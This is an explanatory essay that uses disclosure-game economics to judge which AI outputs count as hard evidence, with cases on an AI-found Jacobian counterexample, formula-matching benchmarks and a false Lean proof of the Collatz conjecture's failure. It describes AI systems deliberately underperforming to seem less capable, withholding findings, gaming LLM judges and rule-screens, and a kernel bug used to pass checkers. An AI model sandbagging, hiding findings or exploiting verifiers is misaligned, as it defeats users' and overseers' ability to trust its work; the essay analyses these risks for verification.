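# Which AI Outputs Count as Hard Evidence: Proofs, Tests, Data and Citations

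## What disclosure models mean by evidence that cannot be forged

A disclosure game is an economic model in which one party, the sender, knows something and chooses what to show another party, the receiver, who has to act on it. The sender might be a seller who knows the quality of her goods, with a buyer deciding what to pay, or a manager who knows how the firm's projects are going, with investors pricing the shares. Economists distinguish cheap talk, which the sender can send freely whether or not it is true ("this is an excellent car"), from hard evidence, which she can produce only if the claim it supports is true.

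The distinction now has a practical use in deciding which AI outputs to rely on. AI systems give people proofs, programs, reports of experiments, citations and written arguments, often ones the recipients could not have produced themselves. An AI system can write any text, including a false proof or a reference to a paper that does not exist. So if some AI output is hard evidence, it must be for some reason other than being difficult to write, and disclosure models can help identify that reason.

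### Types and the documents they can show

In disclosure models, the sender's type, t, is everything the sender knows that the receiver does not. For a seller, t might be the value of the good. Each type can show a set of documents, E(t), where "document" covers objects and demonstrations as well as paper. Evidence is hard when E(t) varies with t, so that some types can show a document that others cannot. If E(t) is the same for every t, showing a document is cheap talk, because every other type could have shown it too.

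Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey of this literature, use the example of a piano. A pianist can play a sonata or bang on the keys. Someone who cannot play can only bang. The sonata therefore proves that the player is a pianist, while banging proves nothing, since pianists can bang too. It follows that nobody can prove that she is unable to play. (The survey writes M(t) for the set of documents and keeps the letter E for the facts that they prove, but the two descriptions are equivalent.)

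In general, showing a document proves only that the sender is one of the types who have it. Ben-Porath and colleagues apply this to a deed with someone's name on it, which proves that she has either owned a house or acquired "a forged document". The model can therefore treat a forger as one more type who can show the deed, and what the receiver learns depends on how common forgers are.

Cheap talk can carry some information if what the sender wants depends on what she knows. But a lawyer wants to win and a seller wants to make the sale, whatever the facts are. According to the survey, senders like these cannot credibly convey any information without evidence.

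### Unraveling

The formal study of hard evidence began with two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Both found that if sellers can prove what they know, even the sellers of bad goods end up revealing it.

A seller has a good worth 0, 50 or 100, with equal probability, and a certificate that states its true value. She can show the certificate or stay silent, and the buyer pays what he expects the good to be worth. If every seller stays silent, the price is 50, so a seller whose good is worth 100 does better by showing her certificate and getting 100. A silent seller's good must then be worth 0 or 50, and the price without a certificate falls to 25. At that price, a seller whose good is worth 50 prefers to show her certificate too. A silent seller's good must now be worth 0, so the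 buyer pays nothing. Economists call this chain unraveling. The starting probabilities do not matter, because at every step the best of the silent sellers' goods is worth more than the average of those goods.

In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. A label promising at least six apples would be true of a box with 70, but the buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with more would have promised more. The buyer assumes the worst that the evidence allows, which economists call having "skeptical beliefs".

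The argument needs several assumptions, and the same three goods show what happens without each.

Both papers assume that nobody can show a false certificate. Grossman justifies this by saying that the buyer can check the claim at no cost after the sale, by counting the oranges or weighing the diamond, and can hold the seller to a warranty. He sets aside claims that are too vague or too expensive to check, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Milgrom mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws.

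The buyer also has to know that the seller has a certificate. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces the study of this problem to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. Suppose half of the sellers at each value have no certificate. Those who can prove their goods are worth 50 or 100 do so. The sellers who stay silent are those without certificates and those hiding proof that their goods are worthless. Their goods are worth 37.5 on average, so a seller who hides proof that her good is worthless gets 37.5 for it.

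Showing the certificate must be cheap enough. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives the exact condition, which is that a cost rules out unraveling only if some seller, after paying it, would end up with less than the worst good fetches. Here the worst good fetches 0, so the cost has to exceed 50. At a cost of 60, the seller of a 50 good would lose 10 by showing her certificate, so she stays silent. At a cost of 40, full disclosure is still an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. But in a second equilibrium she stays silent, because silence then brings her 25 and showing the certificate would leave her with 10.

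Finally, the seller has to benefit when the buyer thinks better of the good. Suppose the price is fixed at 40 and the buyer can only accept or refuse. The average good is worth 50, so he buys even if every seller is silent. The owner of a good worth 100 could prove its value but would gain nothing by it. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that in cases like this full disclosure is still possible but is no longer the only outcome.

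### Proving part of the truth

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes a classical set-up in which the sender cannot lie but can withhold some of the truth. Complete provability adds the assumption that she has a document proving every true fact. Under partial provability, which is the usual case in practice, she has documents for only some true facts.

Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives the example of a person with $20, who can prove that she has at least $10 by putting $10 on the table but can never prove that she has no more hidden. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a new hedge fund that trades with its own money for a while before it opens to investors, who do not know when that period began. The manager can drop the early months from the record and show only the later ones. Every return she shows is real, but investors stay suspicious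 because, however long the record, they cannot rule out a bad stretch before it. Unraveling fails because she cannot prove that the record is complete.

Milgrom concedes that verification takes "an extreme form" in his result, since the buyer has to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts about the product. He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. In one equilibrium, the seller shows the most favorable items and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest item shown.

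A decision maker can learn a lot from limited proof if somebody has a reason to use it. Lipman and Seppi, in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, studied how much a decision maker can learn from interested parties who can prove very little. Lipman's lectures include a similar example. One lawyer wants the judge to find large damages and the other wants small ones. Only the second lawyer has evidence, and she can use it only to prove that the damages do not equal one figure of her choice. The first lawyer names a figure. If the second refutes it, the judge adopts the second lawyer's figure, and otherwise he accepts the first lawyer's. The first lawyer then does best to name the true amount, because it is the only figure that her opponent cannot refute. The judge therefore learns the true amount, though the scheme depends on the second lawyer wanting to refute an overstated figure.

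### Documents that exist only in some states

In *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, Bull and Watson (2002) study contracts enforced by a court that can act only on what the parties hand in. In their model, hard evidence is a document that exists in some states of the world and not in others. In their example, the two states are that a debtor has paid a creditor or has not.

| Document | Available if the debtor paid | Available if the debtor did not pay |
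|---|---|---|
| Debtor's receipt | Yes | No |
| Debtor's canceled check | Yes | No |
| Testimony of payment from the debtor's friend | Yes | Yes |
| Bank's notice to the creditor that the check bounced | No | Yes |
| Testimony of non-payment from the creditor's colleague | Yes | Yes |

Bull and Watson call the two pieces of testimony cheap documents, because each is available in both states. They prove that a contract can make the court order different payments in two states only if some hard evidence distinguishes the states. It also matters who holds that evidence, because a party who would lose money by submitting a document will withhold it. A contract therefore has to give the holder a reason to submit it.

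A missing document can also be evidence. The canceled check is positive evidence of payment, and its absence is negative evidence, which suggests that no payment took place. In an earlier version of the paper, Bull and Watson (2001) cite an 1845 case, State v. Simons, about a man accused of selling spirits without a license. The prosecution offered no evidence that he lacked one, but the court held that his failure to produce a license was enough. That inference works because a licensed seller would have wanted to show the license. It doesn't work when someone gains by hiding a document.

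The earlier version also contains the example closest to the case of AI. The parties can write "a occurred" on a piece of paper and submit it whether the state is a or b, so submitting it does not distinguish a from b.

### The price of a certificate when some are false

So far every certificate has been genuine. Now suppose the good is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and sellers of worthless goods can forge certificates at no cost. The buyer checks each certificate, accepting every genuine one and accepting a forgery with probability q, the false-acceptance rate. Every seller of a worthless good will forge one, since she gets nothing if it is rejected and would get nothing without it.

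Out of 200 sellers, 100 have good goods and pass the check. Of the other 100, 100q pass. The share of accepted certificates that are for good goods is therefore 100/(100 + 100q), or 1/(1+q), and a buyer who pays the expected value pays 100/(1+q).

- With q = 0, the certificate is worth 100. This is hard evidence in the full sense.
- With q = 0.1, it is worth 90.91.
- With q = 1, it is worth 50, exactly what the buyer would have paid with no certificate at all.

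In the middle case, the buyer breaks even on average, and honest sellers bear the cost of forgery. Each honest seller loses 9.09, and each forger gains the same amount on average because she has a one in ten chance of selling at 90.91. If a forger can try ten times and the check errs independently each time, her chance of getting at least one forgery through rises to about 65 percent, and the certificate's value falls to about 61.

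*Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) distinguishes partial from probabilistic verification. Under partial verification, a sender's type limits what she can report. Under probabilistic verification, she can report anything, but a lie is detected with some probability. The calculation above assumes probabilistic verification. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) considers a sender who can fabricate evidence at low cost because checks rarely catch lies. Disclosure then becomes a signalling game, in which a document is informative to the extent that it costs a liar more than an honest sender. This section leaves aside how that cost difference affects beliefs and continues to assume that forgery is free.

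### Why an AI's output needs a checker

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who reviews the claims of a large language model (LLM). Messages in the model are finite strings of symbols, and the LLM's computing power is unlimited. In disclosure terms, E(t) is the set of all such strings for every t. An LLM can write ten pages under the heading "Proof" whether or not it has found a proof. Every string is therefore a cheap document by Bull and Watson's definition.

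Some strings can still settle a question. Suppose an AI claims that 8,051 is not prime and writes "83 × 97" in support. Anyone can multiply the two numbers and confirm that they make 8,051. The AI could also write two numbers to support the claim that 8,053 is not prime, but 8,053 is prime, so no two whole numbers greater than 1 will pass the same check. A string that passes exists only when the claim is true. Whether an output is hard evidence therefore depends on both the output and its checker, which is the program, person or procedure that accepts or rejects it. If the reader trusts "83 × 97" without doing the multiplication, it is cheap talk.

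(Being free to write any string is different from being able to find the right one. Nothing stops an AI from typing the factors of an enormous number, but it may have no idea what they are. This limits which true claims it can support. It gives the AI no help with false ones.)

A checker is sound if it never accepts support for a false claim, and complete if every true claim has some support that it accepts. Neither property is much use alone, because a checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Real checkers fall short of both, so Zhang and colleagues certify a review if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest LLM with probability at least 1 − γ. In the certificate calculation, δ is an upper bound on q.

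The ceiling has to hold for every strategy the LLM might use, which is a much stronger demand than a low average error rate. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges agree well with people overall but favor answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. Such a checker could be right 99 times out of 100 on ordinary answers and still accept every false claim in one particular form, so q is 1 for a sender who has found that form.

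For some checks, mathematics guarantees a limit on the probability that a wrong answer passes. One of the paper's examples is Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix products. To check that the matrix C equals A times B, the verifier draws a random vector of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same vector. If C is wrong, each test exposes it with probability at least one half, however the sender chose C. The probability that five independent tests all miss a wrong answer is at most 1/32. At that rate, the certificate in the earlier example would be worth about 97.

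More tests give a reviewer more chances to reject a correct claim by mistake. A reviewer who gets 2 percent of tests wrong and rejects the claim whenever a test fails will reject a correct matrix about 10 percent of the time over five tests. Poor completeness also makes a rejection less informative. If the check in the certificate example passed only 80 percent of genuine certificates, with q still at 0.1, a good with a rejected certificate would be worth about 18 instead of 0. This resembles Dye's problem, in which honest sellers without proof look like sellers who are hiding something.

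For most written arguments, nobody has an upper bound on q. Zhang and colleagues require each application to supply its own. They also ran simulations on two sets of very hard exam questions, with a second LLM as the verifier. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

A check also has a trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for its result to be reliable. For "83 × 97" the trusted base is little more than arithmetic. For Grossman's diamond it includes the scales, the independent party who reads them and the court that enforces the warranty. For a canceled bank check it includes the bank's records and someone's ability to spot fakes. For a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs, it includes the program itself. A false-acceptance rate calculated on paper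 holds only if the trusted base works correctly.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about the sender

In Grossman's apple example, the seller knows the one fact that matters to the buyer, the number of apples, so proving it leaves nothing else to find out. A valid mathematical proof from an AI shows that a theorem is true, regardless of who wrote the proof or why, but it shows very little about the AI. The AI may have found the argument or copied it, and the proof doesn't show what else the AI knows, what its goals are or what it has withheld.

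In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model an AI that provides evidence about itself. Its type includes its preferences, the actions it can carry out and the information it has. A capable AI can pass for a less capable one by doing badly on a test, but a weak AI cannot pass for a strong one. Bergemann and colleagues call this ordering "a kind of hard evidence", because an agent can withhold a certificate but cannot make one up. Similarly, playing the piano well proves ability, while playing badly proves nothing because a good pianist can do it on purpose. The certificates in this model cover only capability, so the designer has to deal with preferences through rewards and restrictions on what the AI may do.

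An AI might search a program for security flaws and report three, each with a working demonstration. The demonstrations are hard evidence of those three flaws, but they do not show whether the AI, as the sender, found a fourth and withheld it. The user is in the same position as the hedge fund's investors. Assuming the worst does not force the AI to disclose a fourth flaw, because even an AI with nothing more to report has no document that would prove it. Asking the AI to explain itself does not help much either. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that an LLM's explanation need not describe how it reached its answer, and they check the content of the explanation without drawing conclusions about the process behind it.

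### Unforgeability was always an approximation

An economist could reply that none of this is new. In the earlier version of their paper, Bull and Watson say that a document lies outside a player's set when its cost is infinite "or sufficiently prohibitive". Their example is that a player "cannot convincingly forge a canceled check", where "convincingly" already implies a checker. People have always been able to print a false check, but it was hard to get one past a bank or a court. On this reading, E(t) always listed what a sender could get someone to accept rather than what she could physically produce, with a high cost rounded up to infinity. Economists have also studied forgery without this rounding. Bull and Watson cite a 1999 model by Chris Sanchirico in which parties can forge evidence at a cost that depends on the facts.

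The reply is correct about the theory. If E(t) contains only the strings that a sound checker accepts, the disclosure results apply to AI output as they do to apples. But rounding a small chance of forgery down to zero is harder to justify for AI output. A court can treat a forged canceled check as nearly impossible because banks and courts have long experience with paper and forgers. For AI output, someone has to find out how often a false item gets past each kind of checker when the sender is trying to get one through.

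The tolerable error rate also depends on what share of the claims are true. When half the goods were worth 100, a q of 0.1 still left an accepted certificate worth about 91. Suppose instead that only one good in a hundred is worth 100. Among 1,000 sellers, 10 have genuine certificates and 990 have worthless goods, and 99 of the forgeries pass. An accepted certificate is then worth about 9. To bring that back to 91, the check would have to let through no more than one forgery in a thousand.

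## A counterexample anyone can compute: the Jacobian conjecture

A witness is a concrete object whose properties settle a claim by direct calculation. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a witness that 8,051 is not prime. A forger may get past a check that sometimes errs by trying repeatedly, but can't find a witness for a false claim because none exists.

In July 2026 an AI system found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The counterexample is more complicated than a pair of factors, but anyone who remembers some calculus can check it by hand.

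### The conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). An output (a, b) must have come from (a, b − a²), so the inverse is a polynomial map too.

The Jacobian determinant of a map at a point is the determinant of a square table of the map's partial derivatives there, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The determinant's absolute value is the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks small regions around the point. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere.

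Any polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a Jacobian determinant that is the same nonzero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture is the converse, that any polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. A nonzero determinant guarantees that the map can be undone near each point. The conjecture is therefore that local invertibility implies global invertibility, as Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

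The one-variable case is easy, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the general question in 1939, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Many mathematicians believed they had proved the two-variable case, and some published their false proofs.

### The map and the check

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, posted a three-variable counterexample on social media. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he found it with the language model Claude Fable 5 after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem. The map sends (x, y, z) to three outputs:

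- First output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To show that nothing can undo this map, it is enough to find two inputs with the same output. At (0, 0, −1/4) almost every term vanishes, and the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The outputs are then:

- First output: −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
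- Second output: −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- Third output: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both inputs, which no function can do. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives the same output.

It remains to show that the determinant is constant. Where x = 0, the table of derivatives is short:

| | Derivative in x | Derivative in y | Derivative in z |
|---|---|---|---|
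| First output | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| Second output | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros eliminate every product except 1 × 1 × 2, which is subtracted, so the determinant is −2 for all y and z.

For other values of x, one can write out all nine derivatives and check that the terms cancel, but this is tedious. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives a shorter route, building the map in five steps and multiplying their determinants, as the chain rule permits. Here g = 2 − 3xy − x²z, u = 1 + xy, and w = gu.

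| Step | List after the step | Determinant of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, xy, x²z | x³ |
| 2 | x, g, u | 1 |
| 3 | x, g, w | g |
| 4 | gx, P = 4w − 3w² + 2g, Q = w² − w³ + gw | 2g² |
| 5 | gx, P/(gx), Q/(gx)² | 1/(gx)³ |

The five determinants multiply to 2. The last list contains the outputs of Alpöge's map in reverse order, so swapping the first and third changes the sign and gives −2. Step 5 divides by gx, so the calculation leaves out points where gx is zero. But the determinant is a polynomial that equals −2 at all other points, so it equals −2 at these too.

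A reader who distrusts the algebra can test the determinant at random points. Tao notes that it could have been a polynomial of degree as high as 18. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma implies that if the determinant were not always −2, a point with coordinates drawn at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,800 would give −2 at most 1 percent of the time. Three independent points would all give −2 at most once in a million tries. As with Freivalds's test for matrix products, this bound holds no matter how the sender chose the map.

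Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao counted 1,329 coefficients of the determinant that must be zero, but only 360 coefficients that can be adjusted across three polynomials of degree seven. He thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

### What the reader has to trust

The trusted base here is arithmetic, the rules of calculus, and the statement of the conjecture. That statement was published decades before the AI system worked on it, so the system had no chance to reword it.

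The conjecture requires the determinant to be constant and nonzero, and that exact wording matters. Gao mentions an older map by Sergey Pinchuk, in two real variables, whose determinant is never zero and which sends some different inputs to the same output. The map refuted a related conjecture, but its determinant varies from point to point, so it isn't a counterexample to this one. Someone who misremembered "constant and nonzero" as "never zero" would have wrongly accepted it as a counterexample.

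Two days after Alpöge's announcement, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to confirm the derivatives, the determinant and the three inputs. It also confirmed that extending the map to any larger number of variables, with the extra ones left unchanged, gives another counterexample. The two-variable case is still open. A machine check like this guards against mistakes in hand algebra, though it means trusting Isabelle as well.

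Readers can check the counterexample by doing the arithmetic themselves, without trusting Claude. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude wrongly replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open, although a correct map had been posted two days earlier.

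The post did not explain how Fable found the map or why it works. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, thought it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". Mathew said that one could check the map but it would be nice "to be able to tell a story".

Gao credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation, which came within days and starts from the tangent lines of a curve. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so a map that takes a tangent line and a position along it, and returns the point there, has two inputs for that point. The curve behind Alpöge's map has three tangents through a typical point, and his map has three inputs for a typical output. Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the table make the determinant constant while keeping this property. Mathematicians learned a good deal from the explanation, but the map had already refuted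 the conjecture.

### Claims that no single object can settle

The conjecture is about all polynomial maps, so one map was enough to disprove it, though no single map could have proved it. In the two-variable case, Moh verified the conjecture for maps of degree up to 100. Later work has raised that limit slightly, but infinitely many degrees lie above it.

If the conjecture is false for some number of variables, though, a witness always exists. Gao cites a theorem that a polynomial map on the complex numbers has a polynomial inverse if it never sends two inputs to the same output, so any counterexample must have two such inputs. This check is therefore both sound and complete for the claim that the conjecture is false, but it cannot establish that the conjecture is true.

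Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. For 87 years nobody found a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, though one existed with whole-number coefficients no larger than 12.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, observe that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to check. A disproof can also lack one. The unit distance conjecture concerns how fast the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart, among n points in the plane, grows with n, so no single arrangement of points can refute it. An OpenAI model's disproof took 18 pages, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the later version for a proof assistant at 1.2 million lines, whereas Alpöge's map fits in a social media post.

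### Formulas that match to twenty digits

Some AI outputs look like witnesses but have only numerical support. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems with programs that check proposed answers.

Solving some of the problems means producing a true witness. One problem is to fill three 10-by-10 grids with the digits 0 to 9 so that each digit appears once in every row and column. Laying any two grids over each other must also produce all 100 ordered pairs of digits. Nobody knows whether three such grids exist, but a program can check a proposed set completely.

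In other problems, the task is to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate only as a decimal. The program compares the formula's value with the decimal, normally to 20 digits, and accepts a match. Wang and colleagues call the accepted formulas "strong conjectures until proven". The caution is justified, because different numbers can agree to 20 digits. For example, e^(π√163) and 262,537,412,640,768,744 agree to 20 significant digits but differ by less than a trillionth.

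Checking the determinant at random points bounded the error because the map was fixed before anyone drew the points. The number a proposed formula must match is fixed in advance, so an AI system can calculate its digits and try formulas until one fits. To make this harder, Wang and colleagues show the model at most five significant figures and leave out problems that standard fitting algorithms can solve, but neither step bounds the false-acceptance rate.

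In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proposed a formula for an integral from a physics calculation, the formula matched the reference value to 140 digits, and a proof followed. Wang and colleagues print the derivation, and a reader who has checked it no longer needs the numerical match as evidence for the formula.

A match also doesn't show that the answer is a formula of the kind requested. A program that evaluates the integral numerically will print all the right digits and reveal nothing new. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject answers that contain forbidden operations. GPT-5.6 Sol Max, the highest-scoring model, solved 13 problems and gave 16 further answers that matched numerically but broke the rules. GPT-5.4 Pro gave 43 such answers. It would have been wrong to count these as discoveries. The screen reduces that error, but it also adds a language model to the trusted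 base, and Wang and colleagues concede that it may let some loopholes through and reject some valid answers.

### When the verifier is the weak point

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems, each with a custom program that checks proposed solutions. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported one, crediting three people and Claude. Checking the grid means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which is impractical by hand but quick with a short program that anyone can write.

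Other verifiers can check only part of a claim. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the example of factoring large integers within a time limit, which mathematicians believe is impossible without a general breakthrough. A program that factors the test numbers in time very probably relies on something new, but its success does not prove that it works on all other numbers. Passing software tests likewise does not prove that a program works on untested inputs.

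Epoch AI tests its verifiers on variants of the problems with known solutions, and it adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it. It still removed two problems on 31 July 2026, according to the *FrontierMath* update log. One asked for a surface with many singularities, which are points where it is not smooth, and the other for an algorithm to recognize knots that a single crossing change can untie. Epoch AI had concluded that the verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". Adamczewski and Bloom fairly cite the removals as evidence that custom verifiers are error-prone, but the defect Epoch AI describes is incompleteness, meaning that a verifier can miss correct solutions. The notice does not mention any verifier accepting a false solution.

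Some of the remaining problems may have no solution that a verifier could accept, because the object doesn't exist or is too large to check. From very rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI estimates that at least 10 percent, and probably less than 40 percent, are unsolvable. In September 2026 it removed another problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

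## A false proof that Lean accepted: the Collatz conjecture in July 2026

A proof assistant checks mathematical proofs step by step, down to the basic rules of logic. It can therefore settle general statements, which no single example can establish. Its users don't have to follow the argument themselves, but they do have to trust the program. In July 2026, Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, accepted an invalid proof, and so did a second program that people use to double-check Lean.

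The supposed proof was a refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which is about sequences that can start with any positive whole number. If a number in the sequence is even, the next number is half of it. If it is odd, the next number is three times it plus 1. Starting from 6, the sequence continues 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every such sequence eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception. A sequence that entered a loop that doesn't include 1 would refute the conjecture, and anyone could check this by calculating the loop. A sequence that grew without limit would also refute it, but no finite calculation of its terms could show that the growth never ends, so someone would have to prove that it doesn't.

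### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft. Its mathematical library, mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Formal proofs used to be slow to write. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

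Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, and Lean's design makes it unnecessary to read most of them. One part of Lean helps a person or an AI system search for a proof. It includes small programs that fill in routine steps, and users can add their own. The search produces a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's formal language. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks the proof term against fixed rules. The search can be unreliable because the kernel should reject any bad term it produces.

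Lean treats a proposition as a type and each proof of it as an object of that type. ("Type" here means a kind of object and has nothing to do with the sender's type in a disclosure game.) A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. To prove "P implies P", the function only has to return what it received. In Lean's notation the proof term is `fun (h : P) => h`, meaning "take h, a proof of P, and return h". The kernel checks it as follows:

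1. P is a proposition, so "P implies P" is a well-formed statement.
2. The term is a function with one input, h. The kernel records that h is a proof of P.
3. The function returns h, which according to that record is a proof of P.
4. The function therefore turns any proof of P into a proof of P, so its type is "P implies P".
5. The kernel compares this type with the theorem's statement. They match, and it accepts the proof.

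If someone submitted the same term as a proof of "P implies Q", the kernel would reject it at step 5, since "P implies P" is a different statement. In longer proofs this comparison can take a lot of computation, because two expressions can look different and still be equal, as 2 + 2 and 4 are.

Lean also has a proposition named False, which has no proofs. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepted one proof of False would accept a proof of any statement. A mistake that lets the kernel accept a proof of False is called a soundness bug.

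Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in the type theory's rules would therefore produce one in the strengthened set theory. That is good reason to trust the rules, but the program that applies them can still contain mistakes.

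### Axioms, placeholders and Comparator

A proof that the kernel accepts may still depend on axioms its author added, which the kernel takes as given. Most Lean mathematics uses at most three axioms: that propositions which imply each other are equal, a rule for treating equivalent objects as one, and the axiom of choice. But an author could also add the desired theorem as an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof so that the rest of a file still compiles. Lean records its use as an axiom, and a one-line command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on.

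Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that the list of axioms can reveal. The security company, using GPT-5.6, found a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled code could give a different answer from its formal definition. The two answers contradicted each other, and a few lines used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had no bug in this case. The proof relied on an extra axiom that tells Lean to trust compiled code, and that axiom appeared in the list.

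Comparator is a tool for readers who don't trust the author of a proof. The reader writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` for its proof, and the author submits a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then takes these steps:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer.
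2. It exports the definitions and proof terms from both.
3. It confirms that the statement, and every definition used in it, is the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms that the reader permits.
5. It runs the exported solution through the kernel.

The sandbox matters because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds it. A solution that passes all five steps proves the statement in the challenge file, even if the reader meant a different one. This guarantee holds only if the reader's own files are trustworthy, the sandbox works and the kernel is correct. The reader can also switch on nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust. Then only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

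Comparator guarantees less when a challenge leaves a definition for the author to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is "true" or "false", with a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer given. An author could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer and prove that it is equivalent to itself. According to the documentation, a person or another program should therefore also check such solutions.

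### The "disproof" of 25 July

On 25 July 2026, six days after Alpöge posted his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false Collatz proof to a small proof of False and reported the bug. A kernel that accepts a proof of False is unsound, so the bug could now be understood without considering the Collatz conjecture. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. The corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, is dated the same day. According to its release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug could be exploited even when using Comparator.

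Kumar seems to have known that the proof was invalid when he published it. The release notes credit him with discovering the bug. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post by Max and Thomas on the forum LessWrong, Max writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of his company. The company uses Candle, a rival checker that Kumar co-wrote and that comes with a proof of its own correctness. But Max's account is second-hand, and neither source quotes Kumar on what he knew. It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the AI model. The episode is therefore better evidence about what Lean would accept than about whether an AI system would try to deceive its user.

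Max also says that everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. He and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a future one will be harder to catch. Max wins if, within a year of the post, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers and still takes at least 48 hours to expose. Three days passed between Kumar's publication and Gopinathan's report, but experts may not have spent that time studying the proof.

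### What failed

The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type, as in a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one. In some cases the conversion dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it, and a malformed expression in that part could make it possible to prove False.

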